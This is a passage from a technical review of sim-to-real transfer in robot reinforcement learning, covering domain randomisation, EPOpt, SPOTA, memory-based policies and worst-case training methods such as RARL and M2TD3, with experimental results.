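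There is less evidence on grasping. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a policy for picking up mugs from the PhysX physics engine to Newton, and the policy still grasped the handles well. A standard lifting motion took over after contact, so the test covers the approach and the grip but not whether the policy could lift the mug under the new contact physics.

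### From a simplified model to a physical pendulum

Tests between simulators can control everything except the physical target, which matters most. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart, then ran them on the real apparatus. One policy trained on a detailed model. The other trained on a linear approximation that holds near the upright position and ignores friction and some of the rotational energy. Both policies used the same small network and earned one point for every step with the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright.

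In simulation, the linear-model policy balanced the pendulum on both models and followed nearly the same path on each, although the cart swung slightly past the 0.2-metre limit on the detailed model. On the real apparatus, it failed in three of five runs. In one, the pendulum fell after about five seconds. In the other two failures, the cart ran off its track, once after about four seconds and once after almost thirty. In the two remaining runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the detailed model steadied the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

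The second policy is the practical version of the retraining control, and it shows that the real task was feasible. The comparison also narrows down the cause, because the linear-model policy worked on the detailed model, at least from easy starting positions, but failed on the apparatus. The detailed model also differed from the apparatus, but the policy trained on it still worked there.

More demanding simulated tests did reveal the weakness. Xu and Tran started the pendulum from 80,979 combinations of position and speed, many of them far outside the range used in training:

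| Trained on | Tested on | Starts that ended in balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

Many of these starts were chosen near others that had already succeeded, so the percentages are useful for comparing policies but don't measure the share of all possible starts from which a policy would succeed. The linear-model policy was already fairly weak on its own model, so some of its failures may be due to poor control in general. Tests that started only from nearly upright positions would not have revealed this weakness.

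Xu and Tran suggest that the missing friction on the cart was one of the main causes. In their sensitivity analysis, that friction ranked fifth of twelve parameters for the policy trained on the linear model and ninth for the other policy. One could test this by adding only the friction to the linear model, retraining, and running the new policy on the apparatus. They trained only one policy on each model, so another training run might have given a better or worse controller.

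### Six millimetres of table height

Recent robot policies usually train with more variation than the pendulum policies did, but small changes can still make them fail. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy to pick up objects in a randomised simulator, gradually raising the difficulty. When the real table was raised by 6 millimetres, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7 per cent of trials, and a safety stop ended 53.3 per cent.

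Hughes then used the same policy with a compliant gripper, which gives way when it presses against something. The rate of lifts rose to 63.3 per cent, and safety stops fell to 16.7 per cent. Training had used only rigid bodies, so the compliant gripper was also a change in dynamics. This change helped because a soft gripper that comes down too far bends instead of jamming against the table as a rigid one does.

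So the performance lost to a given error depends on the hardware as well as the policy. The same commands can lead to a safety stop or a successful lift, depending on how stiff the hardware is. The table height is part of the scene's geometry rather than a property like mass or friction, but it affects the dynamics by changing when and how hard the gripper makes contact.

The performance loss is the rigid gripper's success rate at the normal table height minus its 36.7 per cent success rate at the raised height. Testing a policy trained for the raised table would show how much of that loss retraining could recover.

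### How the choice of tests affects the result

Most of these numbers come from the hopper, the half-cheetah, the walker and one model of humanoid. All of them can fall over, and a fall turns a small error into a large loss of performance. Performance might drop much less steeply as the dynamics change in tasks where a mistake, such as pushing a box slightly off course, wastes only a little time.

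Averaging over more training runs gives more precise results. With an observation noise of 0.2, Zhao and colleagues' PPO walkers had an average return of 2,522 with a spread of 593. If that spread is the standard deviation across the 12 policies, their average is uncertain by about 170 points, while a single policy could easily be 600 points away from it. The pendulum experiment and *UniLab* used one policy per condition, which is enough to show that a large failure or a successful transfer can happen, but not how often.

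The measured loss in performance can depend heavily on the range of dynamics tested. Suppose a policy works perfectly when the mass is within 10 per cent of its nominal value and fails completely outside that range. It loses no performance if the test masses are spread evenly within 10 per cent of nominal, but it fails four times out of five if they are spread evenly within 50 per cent.

Researchers who propose a remedy have a reason to test it where ordinary policies fail, since otherwise there is nothing to improve. For their trials on the physical humanoid, Lei and colleagues deliberately picked motions with "substantial sim-to-real discrepancies". This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the measured loss is larger than it would be on a typical motion.

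A better test range would reflect how uncertain or variable each parameter is on the target robot. If an engineer can weigh a torso to within 2 per cent, varying its mass by plus or minus 50 per cent reveals little about that robot, unless it will carry heavy loads. Friction is harder to measure and changes with the floor, so a wide range is easier to justify.

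## Training one policy on many simulator variants

An engineer who does not know the exact friction of a floor can train one policy on many possible values, which is called ensemble training. The most common form is domain randomisation, in which the training program draws new simulator parameters at random for each episode and maximises the policy's average return.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over simulators shrinks independent errors but not shared ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies. If each of 25 simulators has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the average error has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2.

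Real errors are probably a mixture. If the shared part has standard deviation s and the independent part has standard deviation e, the error of the average over n simulators has standard deviation

√(s² + e²/n)

With s = 5 and e = 10, this is 11.2 for one simulator and 5.4 for 25, and it never drops below 5 however many variants are added. Beyond a few dozen, an engineer would gain more by fixing the errors the variants share than by adding more variants.

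Averaging also changes which policy scores best. The earlier controller with one adjustable number, k, was optimal at k = 1.2 in a simulator without delay, but with that value it became unstable when a one-step delay was added. The table shows the best k when some of the simulators include the delay.

| Share of simulators with the delay | Best k | Cost without delay | Cost with delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
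| 0% | 1.20 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 1% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 8.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.48 | 3.62 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 1.62 | 3.56 |

Even a 1 per cent share rules out the unstable settings, because a single unlimited penalty makes the average unlimited. But in most robot tasks the penalty for failure is limited, so maximising the average can select a policy that sometimes fails. For example, a hopper that scores 3,500 in 95 per cent of simulators but falls and scores 500 in the rest averages 3,350, which beats one that scores 3,200 everywhere.

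### EPOpt line by line

EPOpt, the training algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced, addresses this by training on the worst episodes. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw N sets of simulator parameters, p₁ to p_N, from a chosen distribution. The hopper experiments used N = 240.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each simulator and record the discounted returns R₁ to R_N.
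3. Find Q_ε, the return that separates the worst fraction ε of the episodes from the others.
4. Keep the episodes with returns of Q_ε or less and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on the episodes that remain, here with one step of TRPO.

With ε = 1, the algorithm keeps every episode, which makes it ordinary domain randomisation. With ε = 0.1, it updates the policy on 24 of 240 episodes.

The selection step approximately maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators:

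CVaR = E[J(π, p) | J(π, p) ≤ y], where y satisfies P(J(π, p) ≤ y) = ε

The hopper that fails in 5 per cent of simulators fails in half of its worst tenth, so its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 2,000. The steady hopper's CVaR is 3,200, so it now ranks higher. As ε approaches zero, the objective approaches the return in the single worst simulator.

The match is only approximate partly because EPOpt runs one episode in each simulator and ranks the episodes, not the simulators. An episode with an unlucky start can therefore fall in the worst tenth even if its simulator is easy. Running several episodes per simulator and ranking the averages would reduce this problem but need more computation.

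Starting with a small ε made learning unstable. The policy can learn what to avoid from bad episodes, but they contain few examples of good hopping, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the smaller value for the next 100. The method also needs a baseline, a predicted return that the program subtracts when estimating how good an action was. Without one, performance dropped quickly after the switch to ε = 0.1.

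### How much the hopper gained

For the main hopper test, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew torso mass, friction, damping and armature from normal distributions, cut off at fixed limits. They then tested the policies on a grid of settings:

| Training | Average return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean model only | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
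| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Varying the simulator during training was enough to nearly double the average return. But with ε = 1, at least a quarter of the results were still below 2,500, which is roughly the return for a full episode without a fall. Lowering ε to 0.1 raised the 10th percentile from 1,354 to 2,848 and reduced the average return by only 5 per cent.

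Some failures remained. The 5th percentile was 1,618 at ε = 0.1, compared with 1,198 at ε = 1. Lowering ε to 0.05, which leaves 12 episodes per update, reduced both the average and the 10th percentile. Rajeswaran and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

The ensemble policies gained this robustness without losing peak performance. At ε = 1, even their 90th percentile performance was higher than that of the policy trained on the mean model. This may not hold for tasks like the catapult example, where different parameters require very different behaviour.

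In the main test, the grid covered parameters that had varied in training. Another experiment fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator and varied only friction, damping and armature. With ε = 0.1, the resulting policy still hopped well over a broad range of torso masses, though the range was narrower than when training also varied the mass. This is probably because a heavier torso and a change in damping both push the hopper off its usual path, so a gait that can tolerate some of one can also tolerate some of the other.

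This is a mild case of what Rajeswaran and colleagues describe as robustness to unmodelled effects, because mass was still a parameter of the same simulator, with the same equations for contact and motion. Moving the policy to another physics engine would have been a harder test.

### Testing for transfer before stopping

EPOpt trains for a fixed number of iterations. SPOTA, from Muratore and colleagues, keeps training new policies until its estimate of the optimality gap, the return lost by not having the best policy for the whole distribution, is small enough. It works as follows:

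1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw several new sets of simulators. On each set, train a reference policy, starting from the candidate's weights.
3. Run the candidate and the reference policy in the reference policy's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the difference in return.
4. Resample these differences many times to obtain an upper confidence bound on their average.
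5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and train a new candidate.

This estimate tends to exceed the true gap, so the stopping rule is cautious, provided that training finds good reference policies. If they are all poor, the estimated gap is small and training stops too early. When a candidate beats its reference policy in a simulator, SPOTA looks for a better reference policy among the others and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

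The comparison takes a lot of training data. With ten reference policies, each trained on as much data as the candidate, only one eleventh of the data goes into the policy that the user receives. The bound applies only to the average over the distribution of simulators, so a policy can pass and still fail badly in a few of them.

Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two physical machines: a ball-balancer, which tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared SPOTA and EPOpt with PPO trained on the manufacturer's parameter values. All the policies had trained with sensor noise, so noise alone does not explain the difference between them.

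The nominal PPO policy had solved the ball-balancer and cart-pole tasks in simulation, but it failed in 38 of 40 trials on the ball-balancer (five from each of eight starting positions) and in all 10 on the cart-pole. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies succeeded in most trials.

This is strong evidence that those PPO policies were brittle, but the 40 trials appear to repeat a single policy, so they are weak evidence of how often PPO training produces a brittle one. The cause is also uncertain. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the ball-balancer's viscous friction may have differed from its nominal value. They propose checking this by training PPO at several friction values, but did not do it because it could take a long time. For the cart-pole, where every policy did worse than in simulation, they suspect a badly worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model.

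In simulated tests, SPOTA and EPOpt kept their performance over a wider range of ball masses, friction values and delays than PPO did. EPOpt did worse than the others near the nominal settings and better where friction was low, as expected, since it trains on the worst episodes.

### A benchmark with mixed results

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested EPOpt on the hopper, the half-cheetah and four simpler tasks, measuring how often a policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. Each task had a fixed version with default parameters, a random version with parameters drawn from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version with parameters drawn from outside that range.

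Their default score is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version. Their interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on the random version. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. The table gives each score averaged over the six tasks for policies without memory.

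| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that "vanilla" algorithms generalised better than methods designed to generalise. But the vanilla algorithms' interpolation scores come from training on random parameters, which is ensemble training with ε = 1. The interpolation column therefore compares two kinds of ensemble training, one that uses all the episodes and one that uses only the worst, so it is not evidence against ensemble training itself.

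The extrapolation column is a poor test of EPOpt because two of its three parts involve training on the fixed version, where every episode uses the same simulator parameters. EPOpt then has no ensemble to learn from, since the worst tenth of episodes differ from the others only in their starting states and random actions.

The rise in extrapolation from 48 to 59 per cent with PPO also comes mostly from one task, the pendulum, which accounts for about 9 of the 11 points. Plain PPO never solved the fixed version of this task and scored zero on extrapolation, while EPOpt with PPO scored 55 per cent. Over the other five tasks, the average rises only from 58 to 60 per cent. EPOpt may simply have helped PPO to learn the pendulum task at all.

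On the hopper, EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score from 40 to 81 per cent, but EPOpt's scores varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points. On the half-cheetah, EPOpt raised the extrapolation score from 39 to 53 per cent, while PPO's interpolation score was already above 95 per cent.

EPOpt with A2C failed completely on the fixed version of five of the six tasks. Packer and colleagues suggest that EPOpt needs continuous actions, since it helped PPO on the tasks that had them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because A2C with EPOpt failed on those tasks too. EPOpt therefore can't be expected to work with every training algorithm.

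Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that policies trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Because they designed the benchmark to produce large drops in performance, it is better for comparing methods than for estimating how brittle a typical policy is. In one task, where a car has to climb a hill, the extreme version was often easier because a stronger push gets the car to the top quickly.

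### Policies with memory

A policy that uses only the current state has to treat a heavy puck and a light one the same way until their movements differ. A policy with memory can compare its recent actions with their results and adjust to the puck it has.

Peng and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that pushed a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. The mass of each link in the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the puck's friction varied by a factor of 50. They did little to calibrate the simulator.

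The policy with memory used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which updates an internal state at every step. During training, only a second network, which estimated the return, received the simulator parameters, so the policy could run on a robot whose parameters were unknown. One alternative policy received the last eight states and actions as extra input.

| Policy | Success in randomised simulators | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
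| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, with recent history as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last row shows a large benefit from randomisation in this badly calibrated simulator. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because the success rates of 89 and 67 per cent come from 25 of 28 trials and 8 of 12, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

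Peng and colleagues then trained LSTM policies, each with one source of variation removed. Success on the robot fell to 29 per cent with a fixed time between actions and to 25 per cent without sensor noise. It was 48 per cent with fixed puck friction and 64 per cent with fixed link masses. Varying the time between actions is a simple way to simulate delay, so the policies seem to have depended more on training with delay and noise than on training with different masses.

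The LSTM policy also succeeded in 91 per cent of trials after the experimenters stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, which changed how it slid. This is consistent with the policy adapting to the puck during the episode, but a single cautious way of pushing might have worked both with and without the packet. One could test which explanation is right by clearing the policy's memory in the middle of an episode and seeing whether performance falls.

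Training a policy with memory can be difficult. Packer and colleagues tested RL², a method that trains a recurrent network to adapt to each simulator over two episodes. Its average interpolation score was 46 per cent with A2C and 30 per cent with PPO, well below the scores of the same algorithms without memory. PPO also did badly with an ordinary recurrent network, so the network may have contributed as much to RL²'s low scores as the adaptation did.

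### When randomisation is enough in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved a limit on how far the return of a policy trained with randomisation can fall below the best possible return on a target system. They assume ideal conditions, in which the target is one of the simulators and training finds the policy with the highest average return across them, among all policies that can use the history of the episode.

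The core of the proof compares the trained policy with a policy assumed to lose at most C in each of M simulators. The trained policy's average return is at least as high, so its losses average at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the target, is at most M × C.

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small loss in every simulator. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the result of at least one action in some state, a policy can start by trying such actions to identify its simulator, then follow the best policy for that simulator. The loss comes mostly from the time spent on these trials and hardly grows with episode length.

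Chen and colleagues express the results in terms of the number of steps, H:

| Conditions | How the loss can grow with H |
| --- | --- |
| M clearly different simulators | log³ H |
| M simulators, some possibly very similar | √H, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Infinitely many simulators, enough of them similar to the target | √H, up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term for the remaining difference |
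| No limit on the time needed to get from one state to another | H |

The results in the first three rows also require that the policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. If the loss grows like √H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no policy's loss can grow more slowly than √H.

A small example shows why the policy needs memory. Suppose that in one simulator the left button gives a reward of 1 per step and the right button gives nothing, and in the other simulator the rewards are swapped. Over 1,000 steps, a policy without memory must lose at least 500 of the 1,000 available reward, on average, in one of the two simulators. A policy with memory can press a button, see whether it gives a reward, and switch if it doesn't, so it loses at most 1.

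These conditions exclude much of the brittleness in the hopper experiments. The episode ends when the hopper falls, so it cannot return to hopping and there is no finite D. Without a finite D, a policy can lose the rest of the episode to its first mistake, before it has learned anything about its simulator.

The bounds are also far too loose for ordinary episodes. Up to constants and logarithms, the √H bound is D√(M³H). With 100 simulators (M = 100) and D = 10, this is smaller than the maximum possible loss only if an episode lasts more than about 100 million steps.

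The result for infinitely many simulators gives a reason not to make the ranges too wide. The main term in the bound is inversely proportional to the share of simulators that are similar to the target. If widening the ranges reduces this share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, that term becomes ten times larger. This is because a policy can do badly on a rare type of simulator with little effect on its average performance in training.

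Linear systems allow more exact comparisons. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to design a controller for a linear system estimated from data. With plenty of data and a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomisation approaches optimal performance at the best possible rate as data increases, but so does designing for the single best estimate. With little data, robust control, which plans for the worst case, does better than randomisation because it can stabilise a system that is known only roughly.

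*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm for computing such a controller. Each iteration lowers the average cost over the sampled systems and keeps those systems stable. Under a further condition, the algorithm converges to the best controller. The paper leaves similar guarantees for nonlinear systems, which include legged robots, to future work.

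### When randomisation is unnecessary or harmful

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained walking policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, without randomising its dynamics, and the policies worked directly on the physical robot. In simulation, the pacing policy stayed upright with 20 kg of extra load and the trotting policy with 9 kg, and both tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually within 5 per cent of the true value, and the robot's delay is usually below 4 milliseconds, so the policies already had ample margin for both.

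An earlier team had failed to transfer similar gaits to the same model of robot without further adaptation. To find out why, Xie and colleagues copied two of that team's design choices. They removed the body's velocity from the policy's input in one set of policies, and made the joint controllers much stiffer in another. They trained each set with and without randomisation, and measured the largest disturbance each policy could survive for ten seconds in simulation.

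| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Pacing, no velocity input | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| Pacing, no velocity input, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | worked |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
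| Trotting, stiff joints, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

Randomisation did not fix either design. It greatly increased the tolerance for delay, but this robot had little delay, and the tolerance for extra mass fell even though mass was among the randomised parameters. Each simulated figure is an average over three policies, which sometimes differ widely. For the stiff joints, the 18 kg average has a standard deviation of 12 kg.

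Randomising mass cannot fix the problem that made the stiff joints fail. If a foot touches the ground earlier or later than expected, a stiff controller still forces the leg towards its planned position, while a soft one lets the leg yield. The compliant gripper in the table-height experiment helped for much the same reason.

Randomisation also reduced the original design's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Similarly, Packer and colleagues found that half-cheetahs trained on varied parameters leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but less likely to fall. A slower gait is worthwhile if it prevents falls, but the Laikago's faster gait was already safe.

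Delay was the exception. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other randomisation, tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomising only the parameters that matter, and only after tests in simulation have shown a need. Delay was also one of the most important parameters in the puck experiment, so the two studies agree more than they first appear to. The Laikago results cover fairly gentle gaits, and Xie and colleagues expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping.

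A range of simulator parameters can include the target's values and still be too wide for one policy. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, then tested them on a target pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5. Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Policies trained at the wrong nominal values, a mass and length of 1.0, scored −771 on the target. Policies trained on masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0 scored −749, which is no clear improvement. Policies trained at values estimated from 50 runs of the target scored −337.

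Rizvi and Tomar conclude that a policy trained on the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum. They do not report giving the policies memory, which could have helped the policies distinguish a short, light pendulum from a long, heavy one. They note that the wide range included pendulums the motor could barely control, and that 75,000 training steps may have been too few for that range. When they moved the target further from the nominal values and gave the policy no measurements, a moderately wide range did help.

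### Randomisation in 2025 and 2026

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how robot researchers came to use randomisation as one part of a larger training process. In 2017, a system trained only on images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018, researchers working on a four-legged robot found that randomising the dynamics was not enough. They first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised what they were still uncertain about.

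OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The method starts with narrow ranges for the simulator's parameters and widens them as the policy improves, so that an untrained policy does not face simulators that are too hard to learn from. Because the ranges grow according to performance in simulation, the method does not by itself show which parameters matter on the robot.

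*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) uses randomisation to train a humanoid robot to copy movements from generated videos. The program changes properties of the surroundings, the robot, its joints and its joint controllers at the start of each episode, and gives the robot a random push every five seconds. One policy receives exact global body positions from the simulator. The policy meant for the robot instead receives the last ten steps of sensor readings and actions, from which it could infer some of what it can't measure.

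*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the dynamics, motors, starting states and camera images during training, with 920 lighting conditions and 957 texture files. The researchers report that these variations together significantly improved transfer to the robot. They did not tune the ranges extensively, and suggest that narrower ranges might need less data and wider ones might make the policy more robust.

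*AffordSim* (2026) tested range width for a different kind of variation, the position of objects. Models trained on simulated demonstrations had to make a real robot put a banana on a plate, with the banana's starting position varying within a 10-centimetre window. For Pi 0.5, the best model tested, success rose from 10 per cent with no variation in training to 30 per cent with a 10-centimetre training window and 50 per cent with a 20-centimetre one, then fell to 40 per cent at 30 centimetres. With ten trials per setting, the final drop is a difference of one trial. The number of demonstrations also grew with the training window, from 300 to 2,700, so some of the earlier gain may have come from the extra data.

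## Training against worst-case dynamics

A policy that maximises average return can still fail badly in a few simulators. An engineer who can't accept those failures can instead maximise the lowest return over an uncertainty set Ω, the set of simulator parameters that the target might have:

max over π of [ min over p in Ω of J(π, p) ]

The max-min, or robust, objective maximizes a policy's expected return under the worst dynamics in a set Ω. EPOpt, which trains on the fraction ε of trajectories with the lowest returns, approaches this objective as ε shrinks towards zero. If the target dynamics lie in Ω, the policy's expected return there is at least its minimum over Ω.

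The worst-case objective ignores how likely each set of dynamics is. In the catapult example, the spring setting with the lowest average height was about 1.25 m, which gives 11 m on Venus and 75 m on Mars. Minimising the higher of the two flights gives a spring setting of 1.03 m and a height of 38 m on both planets. This halves the worst-case height but raises the average from 30 to 38 m. Under this objective, the person would choose 1.03 m even if the chance of being on Mars were one in a million.

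### Why the worst case is hard to find

The worst parameters depend on the policy, so they change as the policy learns. If the person sets the spring for Mars, Venus becomes the worst planet, and resetting it for Venus makes Mars the worst again. The person can alternate like this forever without reaching 1.03 m. If the person instead lowers the setting slightly whenever Mars is worse and raises it slightly whenever Venus is worse, the setting ends up near 1.03 m.

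*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a smooth example of the same problem. One player chooses x to maximise y² − x² + αxy, and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns, each optimising fully, the first sets x = αy/2 and the second sets y = −αx/2, so each round multiplies their distance from the solution by α²/4. At α = 3 this factor is 2.25, so they move further away each round. If both instead take gradient steps at the same time, with the same α and a step size of 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 15 per cent per step.

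Neural networks make the inner search even harder because the return can have several local minima as the parameters vary. A search that moves downhill from one setting may therefore miss the worst setting. Checking the whole parameter range takes too much computation. In their final tests with three parameters, Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes at each of 1,000 settings. Each episode could last 1,000 steps, so evaluating one policy could take 30 million steps, six times the number used to train it.

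### RARL: an adversary that applies forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing parameters at all. In their method, RARL, a second policy called the adversary pushes on the robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary, run episodes with both policies acting, and update the robot's policy with TRPO.
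2. Freeze the robot's policy, run more episodes, and update the adversary with TRPO.

The limit on the adversary's force serves as the uncertainty set. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and one that is too high can let the adversary stop any policy from doing the task.

The method assumes that forces can reproduce the effects of modelling errors. In principle, they can do this exactly for an error in mass. If a torso is heavier than expected by Δm and accelerates upwards at a, it moves as the lighter torso would with an extra downward force of Δm(g + a). For the hopper's standard torso of 3.53 kg, a 10 per cent error is equivalent to a force of about 3.5 newtons at rest and more on landing. But the hopper's adversary pushes on the foot, not the torso, so it can reproduce such an error only roughly.

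Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, all at the standard masses and friction. They then varied the torso mass, the friction, or both. The RARL policies kept more of their return, while the TRPO policies did much worse once the friction changed.

The more robust policies seemed to lose little performance when there was no disturbance. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best TRPO policy. The scores were 5,854 and 5,418 on the walker, and 3,590 and 3,614 on the hopper. However, the only baseline was ordinary training at a single setting, so the experiments don't show whether a learned adversary works better than random pushes or random masses.

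### M2TD3: a critic that sees the parameters

Tanabe and colleagues based their algorithm, M2TD3, on TD3, which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts the return from a state and an action. In M2TD3 the critic also receives the simulator parameters. It can therefore estimate how a change in mass would affect the return without running more episodes. Training repeats these steps:

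1. Choose parameters for the next episode, at random from the whole set at first and later from around the suspected worst settings.
2. Store what happens in each step along with the parameters, and train the critic on the stored data.
3. Keep five candidates for the worst setting and find the one with the lowest predicted return.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise that prediction, and change the candidate slightly to lower it.
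5. Replace any candidate that is too close to another or that rarely comes out worst.

Using several candidates helps because of the local minima. On a pendulum task with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten.

The table compares M2TD3 with domain randomisation and RARL. Each entry gives the lowest return and then the average return over a grid of settings, both averaged over ten training runs. The first four tasks vary two parameters, and the last two vary one over a narrower range.

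| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,130 / 5,440 | 1,640 / 6,320 | −1,770 / −1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,610 / 4,350 | 2,120 / 5,790 | −700 / −80 |
| Hopper | 533 / 2,510 | 468 / 1,890 | 334 / 660 |
| Walker | 3,140 / 4,720 | 2,310 / 4,540 | 60 / 260 |
| Half-cheetah, narrow range | 5,270 / 6,000 | 6,760 / 8,110 | −520 / −420 |
| Hopper, narrow range | 2,880 / 2,960 | 3,420 / 3,440 | 510 / 560 |

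M2TD3 had a better worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, but a worse average return on 13. The loss in average return can be large. On the half-cheetah with two uncertain parameters, M2TD3 gained 490 points in the worst case and lost 1,440 on average.

On the narrow ranges, domain randomisation beat M2TD3 even on worst-case return. No policy can have a higher worst-case return than an exact solution of the max-min problem, so M2TD3's search must have fallen well short of one. When the return varies little across the set, maximising the average is an easier way to raise the minimum.

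RARL's poor scores are weak evidence about the original method, because Tanabe and colleagues replaced TRPO with DDPG, an older relative of TD3, and let the adversary choose the simulator parameters instead of forces. A version of M2TD3 that also used DDPG scored 850 on the walker in the worst case, compared with RARL's 60, so the difference in how the two methods search for the worst case does seem to matter.

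### The RRLS uncertainty sets

*RRLS*, by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), turned these tests into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. For each of six MuJoCo tasks it defines sets with one, two or three uncertain parameters. Each parameter has a range, and the set contains every combination of values within the ranges. These are three of the largest sets, with nominal values in brackets:

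| Task | Friction | Torso mass | Thigh mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.1–3.0 (1.00) | 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | 0.1–3.0 (1.53), back thigh |
| Walker | 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

RRLS also has sets of forces modelled on RARL, such as a push of up to 3 units in each direction on the hopper's foot.

The parameter ranges are far wider than an engineer's uncertainty about a robot they have weighed. The hopper's range for torso mass excludes the nominal value, so a policy trained at the nominal setting is never tested with the torso mass it was trained on. Combining the extremes of several ranges also produces very odd bodies. In one search of the half-cheetah's two-parameter set, the worst setting was usually a torso with under 2 per cent of its normal mass on a floor with nine times the normal friction.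 Giving up average return to handle this case does not improve a policy's performance on a robot that will never encounter it.

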